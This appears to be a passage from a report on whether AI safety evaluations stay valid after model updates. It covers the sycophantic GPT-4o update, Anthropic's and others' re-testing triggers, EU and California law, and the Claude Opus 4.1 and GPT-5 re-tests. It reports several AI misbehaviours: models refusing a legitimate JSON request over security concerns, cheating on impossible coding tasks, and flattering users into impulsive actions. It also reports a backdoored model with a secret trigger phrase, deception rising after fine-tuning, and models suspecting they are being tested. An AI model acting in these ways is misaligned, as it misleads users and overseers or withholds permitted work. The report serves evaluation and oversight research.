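Capability findings can also go wrong in ways that an overall score hides. *ReCatcher*, a testing tool by Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), compares Python programs written by an old and a new model on whether they work, how clean the code is and how fast it runs. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 164 short algorithm problems (HumanEval+) and 1,140 tasks that use real software libraries (BigCodeBench).

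Two of the models had been fine-tuned on exercises in Kotlin, another programming language. On HumanEval+, fine-tuning raised CodeLlama-7B's share of programs with syntax errors by 12.93 percentage points, yet lowered its share of incorrect programs by 1.95 points. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, fine-tuned on the same data, the share with syntax errors rose by only about 1 point and the share of incorrect programs fell by 14.94 points. A dataset's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

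Developers can also merge models by combining their weights without further training. Merging CodeLlama with the general-purpose Llama 2 raised the share of incorrect programs by 18.72 points on HumanEval+ but lowered it by 6.71 points on BigCodeBench. Both tests measure whether code works, yet an evaluator who ran only one would have been misled about the result of the other.

New releases showed similar trade-offs. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4o's rate of leaving out declarations or the lines that load a library was 51.64 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and its rate of incorrect programs was 12.19 points higher. A program without those lines fails when it runs, so part of the apparent loss of skill may be an omission that a programmer could fix in seconds. GPT-4o-mini's rate of incorrect programs on BigCodeBench was 11.39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its code ran significantly slower on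 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks.

Readability changed by less than 4 points in every comparison, and memory use was mostly stable. The study covers only Python, older models and one fine-tuned variant of each open model, so it is better evidence that overall scores hide regressions than of how common regressions are today.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran a much smaller study of more recent models. They tested seven versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, by manually entering 25 programming prompts on the public website, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins remained stable, but answers in JSON, a strict data format that other software reads, changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, which could break a program that expects only the data. On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced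 the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns.

Chishti and colleagues give no rates for these changes, and they compare small models with large ones as well as old with new. They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and they suspect a silent change by Anthropic. They cite an Anthropic report on bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, so such changes do happen. But identical prompts in their study sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain this failure.

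### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer's own update going wrong is a version of GPT-4o that involved no unusual training data. OpenAI began rolling it out in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

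The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the cause.

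Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

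Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) confirms that users had complained.

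OpenAI then changed its release process:

- It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.
- It decided to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for some updates.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little.

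An outside evaluator's mathematics and coding scores for the previous version would probably still have been roughly valid after the update, but any findings about how the model treats upset or mistaken users would have been out of date. OpenAI has not published rates of sycophancy from before and after the update, so the case can't show how large the change was. It does show that an update can pass a developer's regular tests when those tests don't measure the behaviour that changes.

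### Which findings carry over

Many updates don't have these effects. Anthropic re-tested Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental release, and found little change from its predecessor. Ten of the 12 open-weight models in the insecure-code experiment did not become consistently misaligned. Researchers also tend to study the training data most likely to cause trouble, so their results show what is possible but overstate the effect of a typical fine-tune.

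Test results for broad capability survive light fine-tuning best. The evidence is fairly good, since capability held nearly steady in six of eight models even with datasets chosen to cause harm. But it comes from ordinary benchmarks, not from tests of cyberattacks or biology. An upper bound on capability needs more caution than an average score. DeepSeek-Coder gained nearly 15 points in Python after training on a different language, which would have exceeded a tight upper bound.

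Refusals and propensities carry over much less well. Several groups have shown, on different models, that small fine-tunes can change them substantially. It is unknown how often ordinary updates do this, and the evidence does not settle which of the two is more fragile.

Test results for rare behaviour are probably the least likely to survive a fine-tune, because tests easily miss what triggers it. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a secret phrase appeared. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the phrase and 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%. Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which, after some remedies for emergent misalignment, models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

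An evaluator can't use this ranking to adjust old results by a fixed amount, because models differ too much. Fine-tuning on the same 13 datasets produced an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture, so its small shift may not hold under another fine-tuning method.

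## Deciding whether a change calls for new tests

A full assessment of a frontier model can take weeks, and developers release updates too often for anyone to repeat it each time. The effects of a fine-tune are also hard to predict from its description. Developers, evaluators and lawmakers have therefore written rules for when a changed model needs new tests or a new report. These rules use four kinds of measure, often in combination.

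| Measure | Example of a trigger | What an outsider can check | What the trigger can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute grows by a set factor | Very little without the developer's records | A small fine-tune with large effects |
| Measured behaviour | Scores on a fixed set of tests rise noticeably | The scores, given access to both versions | Changes outside the tests |
| Events | The developer adds web search or opens a fine-tuning service | Announced changes | Gradual or unannounced changes |
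| Elapsed time | Six months pass since the last full assessment | The date | A large change the day after an assessment |

### Anthropic's former rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic had an unusually precise rule. It appears in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic first ran a preliminary check to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

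- On automated tests in risk-relevant areas, the model's improvement was worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, such as better prompting and agent software, had accumulated.

The executive in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise Anthropic required no further testing. (Claude Opus 4.1 fell below the bar, though Anthropic tested it anyway.)

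Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, measures a model's performance rather than the computation used to train it. A model has K times the effective compute of a baseline if its improvement on relevant tasks equals what the developer would get by training the baseline with K times the computation. Suppose the baseline scores 40% on a test, and the developer expects from past experience that four times the training computation would raise the score to 50%. A new model that scores 50% then has four times the effective compute, even if better algorithms let the developer reach that score with only twice the computation. Anthropic called the choice of method for measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

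The definition covers pre-trained models, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic had no good way to measure those gains and counted calendar months instead. A month of intensive reinforcement learning therefore counted the same as a month of minor adjustments.

The interval was originally three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Outside evaluators face the same trade-off, since a rushed assessment with weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is.

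The right trigger also depends on how close the model was to a dangerous capability at its last assessment. If it was just short of one, doubling its effective compute could be enough to reach it, and a fourfold trigger would come too late. Under the first version of the policy, tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger level even with six times the effective compute. Since a new assessment was due at four times, this buffer left a margin of 1.5. But Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. The second version replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. It also let the responsible executive set a trigger lower than fourfold when a model was barely below a threshold.

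### How small updates add up

Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed one. This choice of baseline matters a great deal when a developer makes many small updates, for example ones that each multiply effective compute by 1.3.

| Update | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Compared with its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.3 |
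| 4 | 2.86 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.83 | 1.3 |

The sixth update exceeds the fourfold threshold and triggers a full assessment, and the evaluator then compares later updates with that version. If the evaluator instead compares each version only with its predecessor, no update comes near the threshold, and after twelve updates the model would have 23 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed version.

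The six-month limit helps when updates are smaller still. If each update is a 1.1-fold increase, the total increase passes fourfold only at the fifteenth update. With monthly updates, the six-month limit triggers an assessment long before that.

Errors build up if the evaluator calculates the total by multiplying estimates for individual updates. If each update is a factor of 1.3 but the evaluator estimates 1.2, the estimated total passes four only at the eighth update, when the true total is already 8.2. The evaluator can avoid this by running the same tests on the newest model and the last fully assessed one, but this requires continued access to the old model or at least its saved results.

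Misbehaviour can build up in the same way. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and each update adds half a percentage point, most comparisons with the previous version will not detect the increase. After six updates the rate is 5%, and a comparison with the original model is much more likely to detect it.

Neither part of Anthropic's rule measured this kind of change. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, several models became much more deceptive while their capability stayed nearly the same, so a trigger based on capability would not have required new tests. The six-month limit would eventually have required them, but perhaps long after customers had started using the models.

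### What Anthropic put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the fourfold and six-month conditions. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every release. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and sets out the evaluations, the safeguards and the company's view of the overall risk.

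Two events call for an extra analysis between reports. In version 3.4, the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they are:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

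The new rule improves on the old conditions by tying the trigger for internal models to risk instead of capability and elapsed time. A more deceptive model could therefore set it off without being more capable. The trigger for public models still depends on capability alone.

The new rule is looser in other respects. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic should have published an analysis and didn't. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report, but by version 3.4, models it has analysed in a system card also count. If Anthropic analyses the relevant risks in the card for each release, the closest comparison will usually be the immediate predecessor, and a series of modest updates might never trigger an extra analysis.

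The regular reports limit this problem, but six monthly updates, each a 1.3-fold increase, still add up to nearly a fivefold increase. The gap can also exceed six months. A Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not be covered for about seven months.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The baseline is a specific model, so a series of small updates can't raise it. Whether a new model "clearly exceeds" Opus 4.5 is still a matter of judgement, but an evaluator with access to both models can at least test how they compare.

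In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases. An outside evaluator who relies on Anthropic's triggers is relying on the company's own judgement of how much its model has changed.

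### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring its models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities at each "covered deployment", rather than after a fixed multiple of compute. The term covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Opening a model to fine-tuning is one such change, so new tests can be required even when the model's weights stay the same.

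OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company still used the framework on 1 September to classify its Astra model as a critical cyber risk.

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, began with numerical triggers for new evaluations and later replaced them with judgements about capability. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Both companies' newer rules avoid false precision, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether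 a company has followed them.

AISI is more specific and suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. It also suggests testing a deployed model when the developer connects it to new tools such as web search, fine-tunes it for a particular field, lets it process longer texts or offers users a fine-tuning service.

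Most of these events are visible from outside, so a third-party evaluator can use them as triggers for new tests. The airline assistant's new search tool for fare rules would have been one, since the list includes new tools. The list is less reliable for changes that nobody announces in advance, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It is unclear whether that update would have counted as a "significant" change under AISI's list, since only its effects turned out to be large.

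### What the law requires

Legal rules on modified models have different purposes, and an evaluator shouldn't treat them all as tests of whether old findings still hold.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier becomes a provider above 10²⁵. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines apply the one-third rule to a fixed figure instead, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original belongs to the class of general-purpose models that the Act regulates most strictly, and 10²³ otherwise.

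The threshold is far too high to detect the changes that worry safety evaluators. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes all its weights in one pass on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each, or 2.7 million tokens in total. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to tokens, so the customer has used less than one five-millionth of the original computation. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on the same number of examples, and some of their models became broadly misaligned. Staying below a third is therefore no evidence that the model still behaves as it did. The guidelines can still be a sensible way to assign legal duties, since it would be harsh to give every small business that adapts a model the duties of its developer.

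The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to developers that sign it, comes much closer to a rule about re-testing. Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks, meaning severe harms on a large scale, but they may skip this for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To decide whether a model qualifies, the developer compares it with a reference model whose risks it already has good grounds to consider acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference in the new model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Companies evidently expect to use the provision,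 since METR (2025) included a section on such models in the example framework it published to help developers write their own.

This rule uses both measured behaviour and knowledge of what changed, which makes it stronger than a rule that uses only one. If a developer had just added a reward based on users' ratings and had reason to expect it to raise a risk, the developer could not rely on good benchmark scores alone. The rule's weakness is that the developer decides, partly from lightweight tests, whether outsiders will run heavier ones. A small increase at each release could also go untested if the reference model keeps being replaced by a newer one, as in the 1.3 example.

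The code also requires signatories to update the report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools and larger reasoning budgets can all give them such a reason. Developers must also send updated reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. The code therefore uses all four kinds of measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the code and Californian law. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it similarly records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. An outside evaluator could also list, next to each finding, the changes that would invalidate it.

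The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed a more direct approach, which is to compare a modified model's behaviour with the original's and treat it as a new model if the two differ enough. This would catch a small fine-tune with large effects and ignore a long, expensive one that changes nothing important. But someone has to choose the tests and decide how much difference is enough.

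California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far third-party evaluators took part. Each large developer sets its own criterion for a substantial modification and must explain it in its safety framework, so outsiders can compare the written criterion with the developer's conduct. The law doesn't itself require a new independent evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that outsiders played no part.

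### Testing in order to decide whether to test

Rules that call for new tests when a model's behaviour changes seem circular. An evaluator can't know that an update has made a model better at hacking without testing how well it hacks, and the rule was supposed to make that testing unnecessary. The Joint Research Centre's proposal has this problem, as does OpenAI's framework where it covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains.

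A quick screen can help evaluators decide whether a changed model needs a longer assessment. AISI's pilot approach has three levels. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, AISI spends another one to two weeks on manual work, including tailored elicitation and new attacks. If that stage reveals a large jump in capability or a worrying finding, AISI moves on to several weeks of expert testing, and possibly to studies of how much the model helps people with a task.

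OpenAI similarly runs automated tests before deployment and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability. It treats such a score as a signal rather than proof, and may follow it with expert testing or expensive third-party evaluations. Early evidence also led to more testing of Astra, which an earlier assessment had found might be a critical cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations before concluding that it was.

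A screen therefore solves the circularity for any change it can detect, because it only has to show that something has changed. Later tests can establish how dangerous the result is. A screen that finds nothing is harder to interpret, and that is when the evaluator saves money by stopping. AISI regards it as an open question how far light tests can replace heavier ones, and where they wrongly indicate that a model is safe.

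Screening each update to decide whether it needs a full assessment saves work but can miss important changes. Suppose a developer makes twelve updates a year, three of which change the model in important ways. A full assessment takes 20 days of work and a screen takes three. The screen catches each important change 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Assessing every update in full would take 240 days, whereas the screens and the assessments they trigger would take about 84 on average. But the chance of catching all three important changes is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the screen would miss at least one in about half of all years.

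The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but they probably aren't. A screen that lacks a test for some behaviour, as OpenAI's lacked one for sycophancy, will miss changes in it every time. A broader screen helps, but AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so even a low score on one kind of hacking is weak evidence about its skill at another.

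Weak elicitation is another common reason that quick tests miss a change. Automated tests give AISI little confidence that it has seen the best a model can do, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. An update might add a skill that appears only with better prompts or tools, and a quick test would then show no change. Quick tests are also poor at finding behaviour that needs a rare trigger, such as the secret phrase in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

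Evaluators can reduce these risks by not relying on the screen alone. When a model gets a new tool or fine-tuning service, they can skip the screen and run fuller tests of whatever the change might affect. They can also set a time limit so that a model that keeps passing the screen still gets a full assessment eventually. They should always compare a new version with the last fully assessed one, for the reason the 1.3 example shows.

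The evaluator also needs to know how often the screen misses a change. If only updates flagged by the screen get a full assessment, nobody will discover what it missed. OpenAI's framework calls for periodic deeper investigations to validate its quicker tests. These are most informative if some of them examine updates chosen at random from those that passed the screen. A few a year would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, but finding a single missed change would show the evaluator which test to add.

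## Choosing which tests to repeat

When a change calls for new tests, the evaluator has to decide which of the old ones to run again. Repeating only those that seem related to the change relies on a guess about what is related. In a change-impact analysis, the evaluator writes that guess down so that others can check it. There are four steps:

1. List everything that has changed since the baseline version (the earlier version that got a full evaluation), including weights, prompts, tools, settings and safeguards.
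2. Take each earlier finding in turn and ask whether any of the changes could affect it.
3. Repeat the tests behind every finding that a change could affect.
4. For each remaining finding, write down why it should still hold.

In the second step, the evaluator should start from the findings rather than from the change to the model. An evaluator who starts from the 200 failed attempts to obtain another passenger's booking has to ask whether a friendlier model would disclose it. They could miss that question if they started from the airline's decision to make its assistant friendlier, which suggests tests of tone.

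### How security certificates survive a change

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a rulebook from the standard's development board, the developer of a certified product analyzes the impact of changes to it. The developer identifies the certified version and its supporting evidence, describes the changes, and checks each requirement to find which evidence the changes affect. It then updates that evidence, sometimes by repeating a sample of its original tests, and concludes whether the overall impact is minor or major.

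The authority that issued the certificate reviews this report and decides whether the impact is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority extends the certificate to the new version, usually without new independent testing, and publishes a summary of the changes. This process is called "maintenance". If the impact is major, an independent evaluator re-evaluates the product, reusing any old results that still apply. The product then gets a new certificate, and the re-evaluated version becomes the baseline for later changes.

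Several of these rules would suit AI models. The rulebook warns that changing a very small part of a product can greatly affect what the old evidence supports, and that even a bug fix may be a major change. It also treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined impact is major. IPA, the agency behind Japan's scheme, asks developers who use maintenance repeatedly to check the total change since the original certification as well as the latest change. Maintenance doesn't cover attacks discovered since the certificate was issued. A product's owner who wants assurance against those needs a separate re-assessment, even if the product hasn't changed.

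The scheme works partly because the authority can refuse to extend a certificate. Third-party evaluators of AI models rarely have that power, and they often know only what the developer tells them about a change.

### Plans agreed before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices do much of this analysis in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. The plan has three parts:

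- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing and testing the changes, with criteria that the new version must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs and plans to retrain it on more images. The company could commit in advance to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 95% of melanomas in photographs not used for training. If the retrained software meets all the criteria, the company can release it without a new application. If the software finds only 93%, or if the company also wants it to flag eczema, the company will probably need to apply again. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reads it the same way.

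Before a model update, an evaluator and a developer could agree on which tests to repeat and which scores would be unacceptable. Both would then find it harder to explain away a bad result.

The rest of the approach is harder to apply to general chatbots. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The mole software performs one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each photograph. There is no comparable list of right answers for an update meant to make a general chatbot's personality more intuitive, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

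### Linking each claim to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and colleagues applied to frontier AI in 2024, the developer updates the argument as the system changes. Each claim is linked to its supporting evidence, so when a change undermines a piece of evidence, the developer can see which claims to review.

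*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a template for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed a formal procedure for making the change, that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and that continuous measurements of safety stay within limits set in advance. The evidence needs timestamps and links to earlier versions, and the developer records who approved the update.

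The benchmark part of this template is weak because a small test can easily miss a real decline, so testing less makes the condition easier to meet. For systems that lack a reliable measure of absolute safety, Lee and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which requires the developer to show that the new system is worse than the reference by no more than a fixed amount.

The links also narrow down which tests to repeat more for some changes than for others. When a developer replaces a filter, they lead to only the few claims that depend on it, but when the developer fine-tunes the model, they lead to almost every claim about its behaviour, because all the tests ran on the old weights.

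### A replaced filter and a coding fine-tune

Certification works best for products made of separable parts. Under the Common Criteria, a change to software outside the certified part of a product is probably minor if the interface between the two stays the same. Many AI systems also have separable parts. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) describes separate tests for the guardrails that enforce policy, the software that manages prompts and calls the model, and the application around them.

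A model's weights can't be separated in this way. The same weights produce its code, its refusals and its lies, and nobody can identify which ones matter only for programming. Two hypothetical updates illustrate the difference. The first replaces only the filter that screens users' prompts. The second leaves the filter unchanged and fine-tunes the model on programming tasks.

| Earlier finding | After the new filter | After the coding fine-tune |
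|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill, measured without the filter | Keep | Repeat, since better programming may mean better hacking |
| Share of attack prompts that succeed against the whole system | Repeat | Repeat |
| Share of harmless requests that the system refuses | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rate of deception, measured without the filter | Keep | Repeat, although the training had nothing to do with deception |
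| Results of a study in which volunteers used the unfiltered model for biology tasks | Keep | Repeat automated biology tests first, then the study if scores rise |

When the filter is replaced, the evaluator can use the system's design to justify keeping three findings. The filter played no part in those tests, so replacing it can't have changed their results. The evaluator only has to confirm that the weights, system prompt and tools are the same.

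Even separable parts interact, though. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 attack prompts. Without a filter, the model would refuse 800 and answer the other 200. The old filter missed 100 prompts, spread evenly across both groups, so about 20 attacks succeeded. The new filter also misses 100, but all of them are among the 200 that the model answers, so 100 attacks succeed. Each filter catches 90% of attacks when tested alone, yet five times as many attacks succeed with the new one. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the attack test on the whole system.

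Nothing about how the system is built exempts any finding from retesting after the coding fine-tune. The evaluator can still rank findings by how likely they are to have changed. That ranking would put hacking and cheating on programming tasks near the top and deception near the bottom, but deception rose sharply in several of the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned.

The evaluator can skip an expensive test after a fine-tune if a measurement justifies it. If automated biology scores haven't changed and the volunteer study found a wide margin below the danger level, the study's conclusion probably still holds. This justification is weaker than the one for the filter, because the model could have become better at explaining biology to a beginner without knowing more biology.

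### The re-test of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an incremental update to Claude Opus 4, which it had assessed in full in May. The company voluntarily repeated some of the tests on the new model, and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) is unusually clear about which tests it repeated and which it left out.

The re-test included refusals, bias, malicious use of coding agents, cheating on tasks and dangerous capabilities. To look for unexpected changes in behaviour, Anthropic had an auditor model hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each version, based on 290 scenarios. In these conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also seemed slightly more likely to suspect that it was being tested, which concerned Anthropic because it could make the results less valid. Most other results were similar for the two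 models.

Anthropic saved effort mainly by skipping work that needs people. It ran no human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists look for failures by hand. These and other omissions leave gaps in the evidence.

| What Anthropic left out | What has no direct support for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Languages other than English in tests with a single prompt | How often the model refuses harmful requests in other languages |
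| Human uplift trials | How much the model helps a person with a dangerous task |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether the update created weaknesses that fixed tests don't reach |
| Capability tests that earlier models had saturated (scores near the maximum) | Whether the model got worse at those tasks |
| A second set of AI research tasks and a survey of its own staff | How useful the model is in Anthropic's research |
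| New pre-release tests with government partners | Whether outsiders would find the same risks in this version |

The saturated tests are the smallest loss. A score that is already at the maximum can't rise, so repeating the test says nothing about whether a model has become more dangerous. (A saturated test of refusals is different, because the evaluator is watching for a fall.)

Anthropic also had a reasonable case for skipping the uplift trials. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model tested scored below the level at which Anthropic would become concerned. Uplift trials are expensive, and the results would probably have been similar. However, Anthropic says it had improved Opus 4.1's reasoning and instruction-following, and a model that follows instructions better might help a beginner more even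 if its biology scores stay the same.

The lack of red-teaming is more serious, because fixed prompts reveal only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. The refusal rate for harmful requests in English rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. The improvement may well extend to other languages, but a company with customers around the world could have checked with a few hundred translated prompts.

Because the improvements in Opus 4.1 were incremental, Anthropic did not arrange new pre-release tests with governments. It wrote that the third-party assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant" to understanding the new model's capabilities and risks. Lee and colleagues would class this as an argument by analogy, which needs a careful case that the two systems are alike in the ways that matter. Anthropic's automated comparisons provide much of that case for findings about capability. If a government tester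 had found that Opus 4 was far from some dangerous skill, Opus 4.1 was probably far from it too. If testers had tried and failed to make Opus 4 misbehave, the comparisons would provide much less reason to expect the same of Opus 4.1, since the same attempts might succeed against the retrained weights.

Calling earlier results "relevant" is also a weak claim, because a result can be relevant to a new model even if it is no longer true of it. Anthropic could have listed the third-party findings it expected to still hold and given a reason for each, or asked its government partners to repeat only their quick automated tests.

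Repeating tests also exposed mistakes in the original results. In one test, the models received impossible programming tasks and an instruction not to cheat. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, but found while preparing the addendum that the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, so an evaluator who compared that with the published 5% would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled. Anthropic also corrected two of the five scores in a test of the ability to evade checks on synthetic DNA orders. Evaluators doing an impact analysis normally assume that the old findings are correct, and they can find an error in them only by testing the old model again.

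### OpenAI's updates to GPT-5

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. OpenAI repeated its existing tests of prohibited content, jailbreaks, image inputs and factual accuracy. It also wrote two new tests aimed at the change, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for users with signs of psychosis or mania, and ran them on both versions.

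| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, share of acceptable answers | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health, share of acceptable answers | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Extremism, share of acceptable answers | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Factual questions, share correct | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions, hallucination rate | 49% | 52% |

The retrospective runs gave readers their only baseline for the new tests. However, OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. The results are good evidence that the update fixed many known failures, but weaker evidence of how much the model improved in ordinary conversations.

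The older tests were useful for finding side effects. Results improved in ten of the 11 older categories of prohibited content and got slightly worse only for extremism. Factual accuracy also fell a little, which an evaluator who looked only at conversations about distress would have missed. The addendum reports no tests of dangerous capabilities. A small update aimed at distressed users gives little reason to expect new hacking skills, but OpenAI didn't give this or any other reason for the tests' absence.

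GPT-5.1 followed in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the two tests written for the October update had become part of the standard set, so OpenAI could see that GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational version, was slightly worse than the October model on both. It was better than the August model, so a comparison with August alone would have hidden the loss. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version built for longer reasoning, had become slightly worse on harassment, hateful language and sexual content.

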